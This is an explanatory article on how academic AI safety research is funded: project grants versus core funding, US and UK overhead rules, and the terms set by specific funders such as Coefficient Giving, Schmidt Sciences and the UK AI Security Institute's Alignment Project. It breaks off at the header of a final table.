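# Project grants and core funding in academic AI safety research

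## How universities pay for research

Universities pay for research with project grants and core funding. A project grant funds a stated piece of research for a fixed period, usually one to five years. Core funding supports the general work of an institution or research centre, which may spend it as it judges best. Tuition fees, gifts and commercial income often cover the remaining costs. The mix of funding affects how long a research group can employ people, what equipment it can run and who decides what it studies next.

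University groups that work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, follow the same accounting rules as any other department. Those rules differ between countries, but the example of one ordinary post illustrates most of the terms.

### One researcher's post

Suppose a group wins a three-year grant to test whether language models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. It hires a postdoctoral researcher, someone with a recent doctorate, on a contract that ends when the grant does. Her salary, her conference travel and the computing time for her experiments are direct costs, meaning costs that the university can trace to one project.

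The cost of a researcher's office is hard to assign to one project, because the university heats, cleans and repairs the whole building and dozens of projects share it. The same is true of the contract office, whose staff check the terms of every grant. These are indirect costs, or overhead. The US federal rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), define them as costs with a common purpose that nobody could readily assign to one activity "without effort disproportionate to the results achieved". A university could meter the electricity at one desk, for example, but reading the meter would cost more than the electricity. Because the definition depends on how hard a cost is to assign, an indirect cost may be as necessary to the research as a direct one.

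British funders classify costs a little differently. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that brings together the country's seven research councils, which award project grants. Under UKRI's *How to include costs in your application*, the researcher's salary is "directly incurred", because payroll records show the actual amount. Her office is a "directly allocated" cost, which the university charges based on an estimate, and only central services such as personnel, finance and IT are "indirect". An American university would count both the office and the central services as overhead, and people in Britain often do the same in everyday usage.

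If a group's grant ends five months before its next one starts, neither grant covers a researcher's salary in between, and she leaves unless the university finds the money elsewhere. In *Exploring the value of QR in supporting researcher-scale activities*, Ioppolo and Wooding (2021) tried to measure how often the University of Cambridge fills such gaps. They searched ten years of personnel records for staff whose pay moved from a grant to central university funds and then back to a grant. These cases made up over 8 per cent of fixed-term posts in medicine and the life sciences, and 2 per cent in the arts and humanities. Most of the periods on central funds lasted less than a year, and most of the people involved were support staff or junior researchers.

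The study behind these figures counted cases over a decade, so the share of posts that depend on central money at any one time must be much smaller. *Does the UK really need a dual-support system for research?* (Grove, 2025) mistakenly presents the figures as that share. The count probably misses some bridging, because departments can also move people for a few months onto another grant with spare money. The records cover only Cambridge, which is rich, and a poorer university may let more of these people go.

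### The American system: a negotiated rate

In the United States, the federal government pays overhead as a percentage on top of direct costs. Azoulay, Gross and Sampat (2025), in *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy*, trace the practice to the Second World War, when the Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, needed universities to turn their laboratories over to war work. The office's principle was that universities should neither profit nor lose. In 1942 Bush set the overhead payment to universities at 50 per cent of the salaries on each contract, a figure that one contemporary called more or less arbitrary. After the war, auditors found that 51 per cent of the large contractors had been overpaid, and these contractors had to return some of the money.

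In 1945 a committee advising Bush proposed core funding for universities in peacetime, in the form of "automatic" matching funds that they could spend on whatever research and staff they chose. The plan never took hold, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which became the main funder of medical research, chose competitive project grants instead. It paid overhead at a flat 8 per cent. Universities complained that they lost money on every grant, and the limit rose to 15 per cent in 1958 and 20 per cent in 1963. Congress removed the limit in 1966, and each university has negotiated its own rate since then.

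This history explains why Americans argue so much about overhead. The United States has no centrally funded national university system, and its government mostly funds projects, so overhead payments are the main way federal research money supports buildings and shared services.

A university calculates its overhead rate in three steps. First, it excludes overhead that the government refuses to reimburse, such as marketing, and removes certain items from its direct costs. The remaining direct costs are the base, which the rules call modified total direct costs. Second, it splits both the overhead and the base among research, teaching and its other activities. Third, it divides the research overhead by the research base. The written calculation runs to several hundred pages, and federal auditors check it before a government agency negotiates the final rate. Most universities repeat the process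 every two to four years.

A good deal of judgement goes into this. Someone has to decide what fraction of the library serves federal research, for instance, and universities have surveyed people at the library door to find out. There is also a ceiling on one part of the sum. In 1991, after Stanford University had charged the government for depreciation on a yacht, the White House budget office capped the administrative part of universities' rates at 26 per cent. With that cap, the formula is:

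rate = (administration ÷ base, but at most 26%) + (facilities ÷ base)

A university with a research base of $500 million might have $150 million of administrative overhead and $155 million of facilities costs, which are 30 and 31 per cent of the base. The cap reduces the administrative share to 26 per cent, so the overall rate is 57 per cent. The university has to cover the remaining four points from another source, and they would amount to $20 million if the cap applied to the whole base.

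The overhead a university receives depends on both the rate and the base, meaning the costs to which the rate applies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the base excludes equipment, rent, tuition remission for students, and any part of a subaward (money passed on to a partner institution) above $50,000. Equipment means, roughly, an item that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000. A server full of graphics processors usually meets that threshold, so the university receives no overhead on the purchase, even though the server needs space, power and cooling.

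Because of exclusions of this kind, and special limits such as 8 per cent on training grants, universities receive much less overhead than their negotiated rates suggest. In a sample of 354 institutions, Azoulay and colleagues found that negotiated rates averaged 58 per cent, while effective rates on NIH grants (overhead paid divided by all direct costs) averaged 42 per cent. Over forty years the median negotiated rate rose from about 43 to 56 per cent, but the effective rate at most of the universities stayed between 35 and 45 per cent. The published rates alone therefore give a mostly false impression that the cost of overhead on NIH grants has risen steeply.

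Overhead rates also influence whom a university employs and on what terms. Azoulay and colleagues report the biologist Bruce Alberts's point that a university that pays a professor from its own funds bears the salary and also forgoes the overhead that the salary would have earned on a grant. The rules therefore give universities a financial incentive to fund posts from grants.

The negotiated system was still in force in the autumn of 2026. In May, the White House budget office proposed rewriting the federal grant rules without changing how rates are negotiated, according to Mondaq's *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards* (2026). A law signed in September blocks the rewrite until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

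### Why a rate is not a share

An overhead rate is a percentage of direct costs, not of the whole grant, which also includes the overhead. If the rate applies to all direct costs, overhead's share of the grant is the rate divided by one plus the rate. The gap between the two widens as the rate rises. A 10 per cent rate adds $10 to every $100 of direct costs, so overhead is 9.1 per cent of the $110 total. A 57 per cent rate adds $57, so overhead is 36 per cent of the $157 total.

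Public argument often confuses the overhead rate, which is a percentage of direct costs, with overhead's share of the whole award. When the NIH tried in 2025 to cut the overhead rate to a flat 15 per cent, Elon Musk complained, in a post that Grove quotes, that universities were "siphoning off 60% of research award money". Even if a 60 per cent rate applied to every direct cost, overhead would be 37.5 per cent of the award. At the 42 per cent effective rate that the NIH pays on average, overhead is about 30 per cent of the award.

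Suppose the postdoctoral researcher's first year at an American university costs $90,000 in salary and benefits, $10,000 in travel and supplies, and $40,000 for a server. The table uses these invented sums to compare a federal grant at a 57 per cent negotiated rate with a grant from a foundation that pays 10 per cent on all direct costs.

| | Federal grant | Foundation grant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $140,000 | $140,000 |
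| Costs to which the rate applies | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Overhead paid | $57,000 | $14,000 |
| Total grant | $197,000 | $154,000 |
| Overhead as a percentage of direct costs | 41% | 10% |
| Overhead as a percentage of the total grant | 29% | 9.1% |

The federal grant's overhead is 57, 41 or 29 per cent, depending on the amount it is divided by. The researcher has $140,000 to work with under either grant, but the university receives $43,000 less from the foundation to pay for the same office and contract staff.

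### The British system: full economic cost and QR

In Britain, the calculation starts from the whole cost of a project. Until the late 1990s, British universities had no common method for costing their research. In *Understanding universities' costs*, Salter and Cohen (2025) describe how questions about public accountability led in 1999 to a national system, the Transparent Approach to Costing. It assigns each activity its direct costs, divides shared costs by a measure of use such as floor space or staff time, and adds a margin for future investment. The total is the full economic cost. Because of the margin, a university can report a surplus in its accounts and a deficit under this system in the same year, which Salter and Cohen call one of the system's more contentious features.

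Applicants to a research council state the full economic cost of a project, and UKRI usually pays 80 per cent of it. That percentage applies to most costs, including salary, so it is not directly comparable with an American overhead rate. If a researcher's direct costs are £60,000 a year and her share of buildings and central services is £50,000, the council pays 80 per cent of £110,000, or £88,000. That covers the £60,000 and leaves £28,000 for overhead, equivalent to a rate of 47 per cent on direct costs. The university pays the other £22,000. UKRI used to ask host universities for a further contribution in some funding calls, but since autumn 2025 it has required none by default.

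Part of the missing money comes from a public block grant, quality-related research funding (QR). Research England, a part of UKRI, pays it to English universities, largely according to a periodic national assessment of their research. The other UK nations have equivalent grants. The combination of project grants and a block grant is known as dual support. According to Salter and Cohen, universities received about £2 billion in competitive project funding from the research councils in 2023–24, and English universities received almost the same amount in QR. Some of QR is allocated according to particular activities. For example, £219 million went to universities in proportion to their recent research for charities, though they may spend that money on any research they like.

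The block grant is the older of the two. Ioppolo and Wooding write that Parliament was already giving universities block grants before 1919, when the government set up the University Grants Committee to oversee them. Research councils developed over the following decades. A 1970 report named the arrangement and explained its reasoning. The block grant would maintain "well found laboratories", and the councils would pay for promising projects inside them. Until 1986, a university's grant depended mainly on its student numbers. The government then began to assess research quality and concentrate research money where it judged the work best.

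Universities now use QR for two competing purposes. It gives researchers time and small sums to try ideas that no outside funder has yet approved, and it supports people such as postdoctoral researchers between contracts. In mathematics and computer science, where a project may need little beyond the researcher's own time, Ioppolo and Wooding found that QR can support a piece of work from start to finish. But universities also use it to cover the shortfall on project grants. Each additional grant that pays less than full cost reduces the money a university can spend freely, so winning more grants may leave it with less choice about its research. Ioppolo and Wooding drew their evidence for the benefits mostly from interviews with Cambridge academics, who have an interest in the money, and could seldom trace a particular result to QR because Cambridge pools it with other income.

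### Core funding for whom

QR is core funding for the university, which decides whether any of it reaches a given research group. Cambridge puts its QR into a common account with teaching grants, student fees and investment income. Ioppolo and Wooding found only a weak link between a department's performance in the national assessment and the amount it gets from that account. A group could do excellent work that helps to earn the grant and still receive little of the money.

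The reverse case, in which a gift is core funding for a research centre but tied to a single unit from the university's point of view, matters more for a young field with private donors. Suppose a donor gives an AI safety centre £1 million a year for five years as general support. The centre's director can keep a postdoctoral researcher on after her grant ends, hire an engineer or abandon a line of work that has failed. The university's finance department cannot use the money to repair the roof or pay the contract office, although the people the centre hires with it will need desks, payroll and legal advice.

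The donor can close that gap by adding a payment for overhead. Two general support grants can therefore give a centre the same amount to spend, and the same freedom in spending it, but leave its university with very different costs, depending on whether the donor pays for the space and services the centre uses.

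## Who funds academic AI safety research, and on what terms

Foundations, government bodies and technology companies pay for AI safety research at universities. Their open calls mostly offer project grants lasting from a few months to three years. The funders differ more in how they treat overhead and when they pay, so two awards of the same size can leave a university in quite different financial positions.

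### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field and supports both universities and independent non-profits. In December 2025, for example, a team from two Canadian universities, Waterloo and Carleton, announced a two-year Coefficient Giving grant of $412,500 to make AI systems safer (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025).

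Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, runs the Science of Trustworthy AI programme. Its 2026 call had two funding tiers, one for requests of up to $1 million and one for requests of $1 million to $5 million or more. Schmidt Sciences prefers joint proposals from several research groups. For the larger awards, it gives priority to projects that are the lead researcher's main work.

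The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a 2026 joint call for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The other funders are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency for high-risk research. ARIA's own programme, Safeguarded AI, pays 100 per cent of project costs. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed the programme's funding as open in September 2026.

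The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads the Alignment Project, a fund that pools money from governments, companies and foundations. The fund typically awards £50,000 to £1 million per project, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which awards £50,000 to £200,000, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

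AI companies contribute to several of these programmes and have a fund of their own. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that it had given more than $5 million to 11 organisations, including the California Institute of Technology. National research councils also fund some AI safety work, on the same terms as any other research.

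| Funder | Award size | Length and payment | Overhead | What it funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Varies | Varies; most awards have an end date | Up to 10% of direct costs for universities, typically 15% for others | Projects and general support |
| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $1M, or $1M–5M and more | 1–3 years, in one-year gifts | Up to 10% | Projects, including posts |
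| Cooperative AI Foundation, joint call | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–1M | 1–2 years; payment depends on the funder | Up to 10% if Schmidt Sciences pays; others may set their own terms | Projects, including posts |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | £50,000–1M, occasionally more | 6–24 months, or 4–6 if UK AISI pays directly; monthly in arrears | None, 20% of labour costs, or a calculated figure | Projects, including posts |
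| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | Varies | Varies | Within the 100% of project costs that it pays | Projects |
| UK research councils | Varies by call | Varies by call | Usually 80% of full economic cost, including overhead | Projects and fellowships |

### What each overhead rule pays

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits a university's overhead to 10 per cent of its total direct costs. The funder calls this limit "non-negotiable", while other organisations can typically claim 15 per cent, according to its guidance for grantees. On $400,000 of direct costs, a university could claim up to $40,000 and an independent research organisation typically up to $60,000.

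Because the limit applies to all direct costs, a university can claim overhead on equipment, which the American federal rules exclude. It cannot claim overhead on money it passes on to a partner, even though its staff have to write the partner's contract and check the partner's spending. If a university has $500,000 of direct costs and sends $200,000 of that to a partner, it can claim at most $30,000 in overhead. A federal grant would also pay overhead on the first $50,000 of the subaward.

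Schmidt Sciences also has a 10 per cent limit but appears to calculate it differently. In the guidance for the joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners give the example of a $1 million award with up to $100,000 of overhead, which is 10 per cent of the whole award, or 11.1 per cent of the $900,000 in direct costs. Coefficient Giving gives a $100 grant with $10 of overhead as an example of a budget that breaks its limit. On a $1 million grant it would allow $90,909. The difference is only about $9,000, but if a university prepares one budget for both funders, one of them could reject it.

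The Alignment Project has a more flexible rule on overhead. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, an applicant can claim no overhead, claim overhead at 20 per cent of labour costs, or submit its own calculation. A university that chooses the 20 per cent option needs no further paperwork, and UK AISI can process the award much faster. If a university submits its own calculation, UK AISI staff decide whether the figure is appropriate. The guidance gives no ceiling for that figure, but the overhead must directly support the project. Only the host organisation can claim overhead, so the grant does not cover a partner university's overhead.

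The 20 per cent option favours projects that spend mostly on people. Suppose a project has £200,000 of direct costs. If £160,000 of that is salaries, the university receives £32,000 for overhead, against £20,000 under a limit of 10 per cent of direct costs. If £160,000 goes on cloud computing and only £40,000 on salaries, it receives £8,000. The two rules pay the same amount when salaries make up exactly half of direct costs:

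20% × salaries = 10% × direct costs, so salaries = 50% of direct costs

A team that trains or tests large models may therefore do better by submitting its own calculation and waiting for the review.

The share of costs that a funder advertises can also be misleading, because a smaller percentage of a broader set of costs can be worth more. The Alignment Project pays 100 per cent of *eligible* costs, whereas UKRI usually pays 80 per cent of *full economic* costs. The British post from the previous section has direct costs of £60,000 a year, assumed here to be all salary, and £50,000 for buildings and central services. UKRI pays £88,000 of the £110,000 total. With the Alignment Project's 20 per cent option, the university receives £72,000 (65 per cent of the full cost), and a grant with Coefficient Giving's limit pays at most £66,000 (60 per cent). If the university instead submitted its own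 calculation to the Alignment Project, it would receive more than UKRI pays as long as UK AISI accepted over £28,000 of the £50,000.

Universities can move some costs from overhead into the direct budget. UK AISI's cost guidance lets them charge a project manager as a personnel cost if that person directly supports the project's activities. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) classes office rent and utilities as overhead. British universities normally class office costs as "directly allocated", so their finance staff have to rearrange the usual budget for this fund. Coefficient Giving defines overhead as general costs "not directly allocated to or identified with a specific project". A lab manager may therefore fit in a grant's direct budget if she records the hours she spends on it, but probably would not without those records.

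### How long the money lasts

A research group may not be able to rely on funding for the full length of its award. Schmidt Sciences funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's guidance for the joint call. Schmidt Sciences does not guarantee renewal, and it decides whether to fund each further year based partly on the group's annual reports on progress and spending. A group with a three-year award on these terms is assured of funding for one year and has a good chance of two more if the work goes well.

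That arrangement complicates hiring a postdoctoral researcher for three years. Some universities must hold the money for the entire contract before they can advertise the post. Schmidt Sciences says it can pay several years of a postdoctoral salary in advance if the university shows that it has this requirement. Other universities must choose between offering shorter contracts and risking that the later gifts never arrive.

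The Alignment Project's first round was for shorter projects. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Its cost guidance is based on the shorter period, so it excludes long-term capital spending and staff training. A group could use the grant to hire a postdoctoral researcher or pay a doctoral student for the months spent on the project, but not to fund a full four-year PhD.

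Recruitment is a problem for projects this short. UK AISI wanted them to start within about two weeks of a signed agreement, and during the application period one researcher pointed out that this left no time to hire anyone. UK AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable and that it would consider later start dates. Even so, groups that already have staff have an advantage because they can start at once.

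The rules on who may lead a project also favour established staff. The lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host for the whole award. A postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends halfway through would need an extension first, and most doctoral students cannot lead a project. If the lead applicant moves to another university, the funding agreement ends and the money cannot be transferred.

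Coefficient Giving's grants can be easier to spend over a longer period. Most have an end date, according to Coefficient Giving, by which the group must spend the money or commit it through a contract or purchase order. If a group has unspent money from a restricted grant, it can ask for an extension or return the balance. But some awards have no end date, so the group can keep spending the money on the same project until it runs out. A researcher whose experiments take longer than planned could then stay for a few more months without a new application, but she could not use the money for a different project unless the funder agreed to change the grant.

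### When the university receives it

Under the Alignment Project, the university normally spends first and claims the money back from UK AISI, which pays monthly once the group has reported on its milestones. In exceptional cases, UK AISI may make one payment in advance. The Challenge Fund works the same way.

If a group wins £450,000 for a year's work and spends it evenly, its university has to cover £37,500 for the first month before any money arrives. If a report is late or UK AISI questions it, the university may have to cover two or three months of spending. A large university can do this easily. It is harder for a small non-profit that hosts an independent researcher, and these hosts were also eligible for the programme.

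Annual gifts put less strain on the university's cash because Schmidt Sciences does not require the group to spend first and claim the money back later. The strain comes at the end of each year, when salaries are still due even if the next gift has not arrived.

### Posts and centres

All of these programmes can create jobs, but the jobs are tied to particular projects. A Schmidt Sciences award of $5 million over three years would bring in almost $1.7 million a year, enough to employ a team the size of a small research centre. The team would have to propose a specific piece of research to get the money, and the second and third years' gifts would depend on its progress. The funders also provide non-cash support, such as computing and software engineers.

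Public money also supports lasting posts and centres in AI more broadly. UKRI is funding 20 Turing AI Fellows, whose work ranges from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety. A fellowship supports a person for longer than most of the awards above, although the fellow still has to propose a programme of research. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) describes a larger investment in AI labs at the two universities. Neither scheme is specific to safety, so safety groups have to compete with all other AI research for the money.

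British public funding may move further towards large awards. From October 2026, UKRI is concentrating the part of its budget that serves government and societal priorities on larger and longer-term investments, partly to reduce the work of applying. The change could help an established centre that can put together a big proposal, but a lecturer who needs one postdoctoral researcher would gain little unless she could join somebody else's bid.

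### The Alignment Project's first round and what followed

The Alignment Project, the clearest recent example of a large public call for this kind of research, opened in July 2025 with £15 million and drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute's staff shortlisted 101 proposals and made 60 awards. That is about one in 13 applications and more than half of the shortlist.

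Official pages disagree about how much money the winners received. The announcement of the awards gives £27 million as the total funding available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) also describes the £27 million as funding to be made available. By August, however, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reported that the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Both accounts could be right if the funders made further awards after February. If the whole sum went to 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000. The average in cash may be lower, because none of these pages separates cash from the cloud computing that Amazon provides.

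The winners include academics at Yale, MIT and Stanford, but also LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so the £27 million is an upper limit on what universities received. Some of it went to 60 quite different kinds of work, in fields from economics to learning theory.

In February, both UK AISI and the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, applications were closed and UK AISI thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme that year. It expected to run further academic grant programmes but didn't name any. In October, the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute, part of a package of around £600 million. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts among the measures, but no new programme of academic safety grants.

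Groups that hired people in the first round cannot plan on a second award from the same fund. A researcher who started on a 12-month award in spring 2026 will need new money by spring 2027. UK AISI's remaining public option, the Challenge Fund, is much smaller. The UK government put its total at £5 million when the fund opened in March 2025, with a limit of £200,000 per project.

### How much of the money is tied to projects

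Spending on AI safety as a whole has grown quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum that its compilers update, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, with $1 billion expected in 2026. Three other funders on the list, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation, gave a combined $90 million in 2025 and expect to give $700 million in 2026. The total for all four would then rise from $490 million to $1.7 billion. The compilers warn that some money may be counted twice, because one funder sometimes gives through another.

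These totals don't show how much money reaches universities, because the bulletin lists it by funder, not by type of recipient. They also cover far more than research. For 2024, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counts only about $12 million from the same funder that year for technical alignment and oversight projects. Much of the difference presumably comes from what each count includes, and the larger figure greatly overstates the budget for academic research.

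The split between project funding and general support is easier to judge for open calls than for foundations' direct grants. The Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund, the Science of Trustworthy AI programme and the joint call all fund specified research projects, so a university group that relies on these calls gets almost no general support.

Coefficient Giving's direct grants are harder to classify as project or core funding, since it gives some organisations general support and its recent university grants vary in scope. The Waterloo grant is for research on a stated problem. So is a $1.65 million grant of May 2025 to the University of Texas at Austin for work on AI safety and computational complexity theory, recorded in Longterm Wiki (2026), a database that copies funders' published grants. Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin* also lists an earlier gift of $885,000 over two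 years for AI safety research and field-building under two named academics, a purpose broad enough to leave them real choice about what to study.

Of the money in these three grants, 70 per cent is for stated research and 30 per cent is for the broader purpose. None of it is labelled general support. Together with the rules of the open calls, this suggests that project grants make up most of the money universities receive for AI safety, probably by a wide margin. But the estimate is weak because three grants are a tiny, unsystematic sample. The bulletin counts 226 from Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone, and a single large gift to a university centre could change the percentages completely.

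Grant descriptions are also poor evidence of what a group may do with its money. Schmidt Sciences uses one-year gifts to pay for projects, so the word "gift" does not show that a group can spend the money as it likes. A better estimate would need the award letters, which set out whether a group must return unspent money and whether it can change its research without the funder's permission.

At least one recent grant outside universities is broader in purpose and nearly ten times the size of the three university grants combined. In September 2025, Coefficient Giving recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, an independent research non-profit, to expand its technical research team, according to Longterm Wiki.

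## Three views of what funders should pay for

Donors to AI safety research can pay for university projects and keep overhead low, pay universities' full costs and add core funding, or support organisations outside universities. Each policy has serious defenders, but few of them have AI safety in mind. The debate over overhead is mostly among foundations, universities and economists concerned with medical research or science as a whole. The case for independent organisations comes largely from people who run them.

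### Fund projects and keep overhead low

Most of the field's private funders follow this policy, but they have said little in public about why. Coefficient Giving does not explain its 10 per cent limit for universities. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American grant-maker, reveals a little more. In *A step toward supporting the true cost of nonprofits' work*, it tells US non-profits that it will accept the overhead rate they propose or discuss it with them, and it sets no maximum. For universities, however, it presumes a rate of 10 per cent. Hewlett evidently does not object to overhead as such, so it must think that universities are in a different position.

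In Statecraft's interview *How to Save Science Funding*, the economist Pierre Azoulay, who co-wrote *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy*, discusses the difference between what the federal government and other funders pay for overhead. The government has already helped pay for university laboratories through the overhead on its own grants. Azoulay says it gets more for its money if other funders "piggyback on that investment", and that some of them might not fund the research at all if it cost them more.

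An invented example shows why this can suit everyone. Suppose a university spends $5 million a year on a building that houses 100 projects, or $50,000 per project. One more project might add only $5,000, for electricity and a few hours of the contract office's time, because the university would heat the building anyway. If a donor pays $140,000 in direct costs plus 10 per cent overhead, the university receives $14,000 in overhead, which is $9,000 more than the project added to its bills. A donor who paid the average cost instead would spend $36,000 more for the same research.

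The $14,000 figure works for the hundred-and-first project, but if every funder paid that amount, the university would collect only $1.4 million towards a $5 million bill. The case for low overhead therefore depends most on somebody else continuing to pay the shared costs. American foundations can count on this more easily than the government can, because they are small. Azoulay's co-author Dan Gross told Statecraft that federal agencies pay for 55 per cent of university research and foundations for 6 per cent. But an AI safety group may get nearly all its income from donors, in which case it relies on federal grants to other departments to keep its building open.

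When the National Institutes of Health tried to cut overhead to 15 per cent in 2025, it pointed to foundations that paid about that much and argued, in Azoulay's summary, that the government was entitled to equally good terms. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative American think tank, had already complained that taxpayers were subsidising the overhead of billionaires' foundations, including Gates, Ford and Open Society. If governments responded by paying less, foundations would lose the higher government rates that make their own low rates workable.

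Donors also want to pay for research that would not otherwise happen. A contributor to *We should prepare for a larger representation of academia*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, would like academics who work on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) to try traditional funders first, because independent researchers have fewer places to go. The contributor makes exceptions for work that traditional funders will not support and for cases where a safety donor's money makes a group more productive in ways that an ordinary grant would not.

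Both exceptions could be large. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. If so, many academics will have a good reason to approach safety donors. The productivity exception could even justify core funding, since ordinary grants seldom pay for an engineer shared by a whole group.

Project grants let a donor compare proposals before paying for any of them. UK AISI's staff could choose 60 awards from more than 800 applications, knowing roughly what each team meant to do. With a general gift, the donor has to trust the recipient's judgement. A donor who endows a professorship in AI safety may end up paying for work the professor would have done anyway.

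A short grant also makes it easier to change course. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, after a surge of interest in the subject. A donor with a few two-year grants in that area could let them run out, but a donor who had endowed a centre would not have that option. It is less clear whether donors should follow a company's lead, because companies drop research for commercial as well as scientific reasons.

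### Pay full costs and add core funding

Universities and their associations make this case most often, and they have an obvious interest in it. The Russell Group, an association of Britain's large research universities, argues in *The impact of QR funding* (2024) that flexible, longer-term money maintains a "pipeline of new ideas, talent and infrastructure" in areas that nobody yet recognises as important. A researcher is unlikely to win a project grant for a problem that no funder has thought about.

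AI safety was once in roughly that position. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who works on alignment, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". At that time, a researcher who wanted to study it needed either a sympathetic donor or money she could spend without asking a committee of sceptical colleagues. The same may be true today of safety questions that current donors consider unpromising.

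The Russell Group also claims that discoveries such as graphene and genomics would not have happened in Britain without QR and its equivalents elsewhere in the UK. That is very hard to establish because universities pool the money with other income. The group is more persuasive when it argues that QR should rise alongside new government research commitments, so that universities have the staff and facilities to carry them out. By its figures, QR instead lost 16 per cent of its real value between 2010–11 and 2024–25, while research council grants grew. A philanthropist who quickly doubles the project money in a small field could cause the same imbalance, with twice as many projects sharing the same engineers and contract office.

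Short grants are an awkward way to employ people whose work serves several projects. Suppose five grants each pay a fifth of a research engineer's salary. When two of them end, 40 per cent of her salary has no funder, although the other three projects need her as much as before. The group can look for two more grants, but only for projects that start at the right time and need an engineer. With core funding, it could keep her and choose its next projects for their scientific value.

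At least one group of safety donors has accepted part of this argument. In February 2021 a fund gave Krueger $200,000 to buy computing for his research group. The group, then at the University of Cambridge, had fewer than two graphics processors per member. The grant record, *David Krueger*, classes the award as "building research capacity". One reason the fund gives is that a professor with a laboratory could train a steady supply of new safety researchers. A donor judging the award as a project grant would have asked which experiments the processors were for.

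According to the universities, low overhead does a different kind of harm by making a field a burden on its host. *Financial sustainability of research report* (2026), from ARMA, the British association of research managers and administrators, describes how universities' financial discussions often treat research as a "loss". Universities UK's *Research at risk* (2025) includes a survey of 86 ARMA members, in which 48 per cent said that their institutions were choosing not to bid for some funding, up from 35 per cent a year earlier, and 41 per cent said that their institutions restricted applications for certain types of funding. Institutions most often restricted applications to charitable funders, largely because those funders pay a low share of full cost.

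That survey did not cover AI safety, and research managers worried about money may have been more likely to answer it. Their answers do show that universities can refuse a grant that pays too little. One respondent also objected to schemes that expect the university to offer a permanent post or match the funder's money. A donor who wants lasting posts may therefore have to pay for them, because making them a condition of the award could stop the university from applying.

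The Times Higher Education opinion article *As cross-subsidisation falters, the UK must rethink research funding* says that British universities recover 69 per cent of their research costs on average, down from 74 per cent in 2018–19. According to the article, this shortfall makes it harder for them to plan ahead and support early-career researchers.

Some funders agree with the universities. The University of California's research policy office complains that funders see overhead as a sign of waste because it is hard to attribute to any one project. It quotes Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, who in 2015 called the usual treatment of overhead "a charade with terrible consequences". Walker was talking about non-profits in general. Hewlett has acted on the same concern for non-profits but still presumes 10 per cent overhead for universities, so a funder can agree with Walker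 without agreeing with the University of California.

One reason to pay overhead, Azoulay told Statecraft, is that a lower rate would push researchers towards work with few fixed costs, whether or not that work was the most productive. In AI safety, a lower rate might favour a study that sends questions to a commercial model over one that needs the university to house and cool its own machines. A funder with no view on which approach is better should not want the overhead rate to determine which one researchers choose.

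He nonetheless takes administrators' claims that grants pay too little with "a huge grain of salt", because they have an incentive to make them. He would replace negotiated rates in the United States with a flat rate of about 40 per cent, close to what universities now receive on average. Gross says the present system may also encourage wasteful investment, because universities can recover the cost through later overhead payments. He would consider a few fixed rates for different types of institution. Both economists reject the 15 per cent proposal.

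The argument for core funding depends on the premise that a series of project grants, however generous, cannot buy some of the things research needs. If a well-run group can include the cost of its engineers, shared machines and time for new ideas in project budgets, a donor can pay for all of them through project grants and keep control of the money.

### Higher overhead and core funding are different remedies

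Higher overhead and core funding both raise a donor's bill, but they are separate reforms. Higher overhead pays the university for buildings, accounts and legal work, while core funding for a centre pays its researchers and lets them decide what to work on. Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform, makes a related distinction in its *Policy on indirect costs*. It separates grants for a particular project from grants for an organisation's entire operations, and applies its 10 per cent limit on overhead to the project grants.

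A donor can choose either remedy without the other. The table shows four ways to divide a $1 million award, using Coefficient Giving's 10 per cent limit and Azoulay's 40 per cent, assuming the rate applies to all direct costs.

| Award | The centre can spend | The university receives | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|---|
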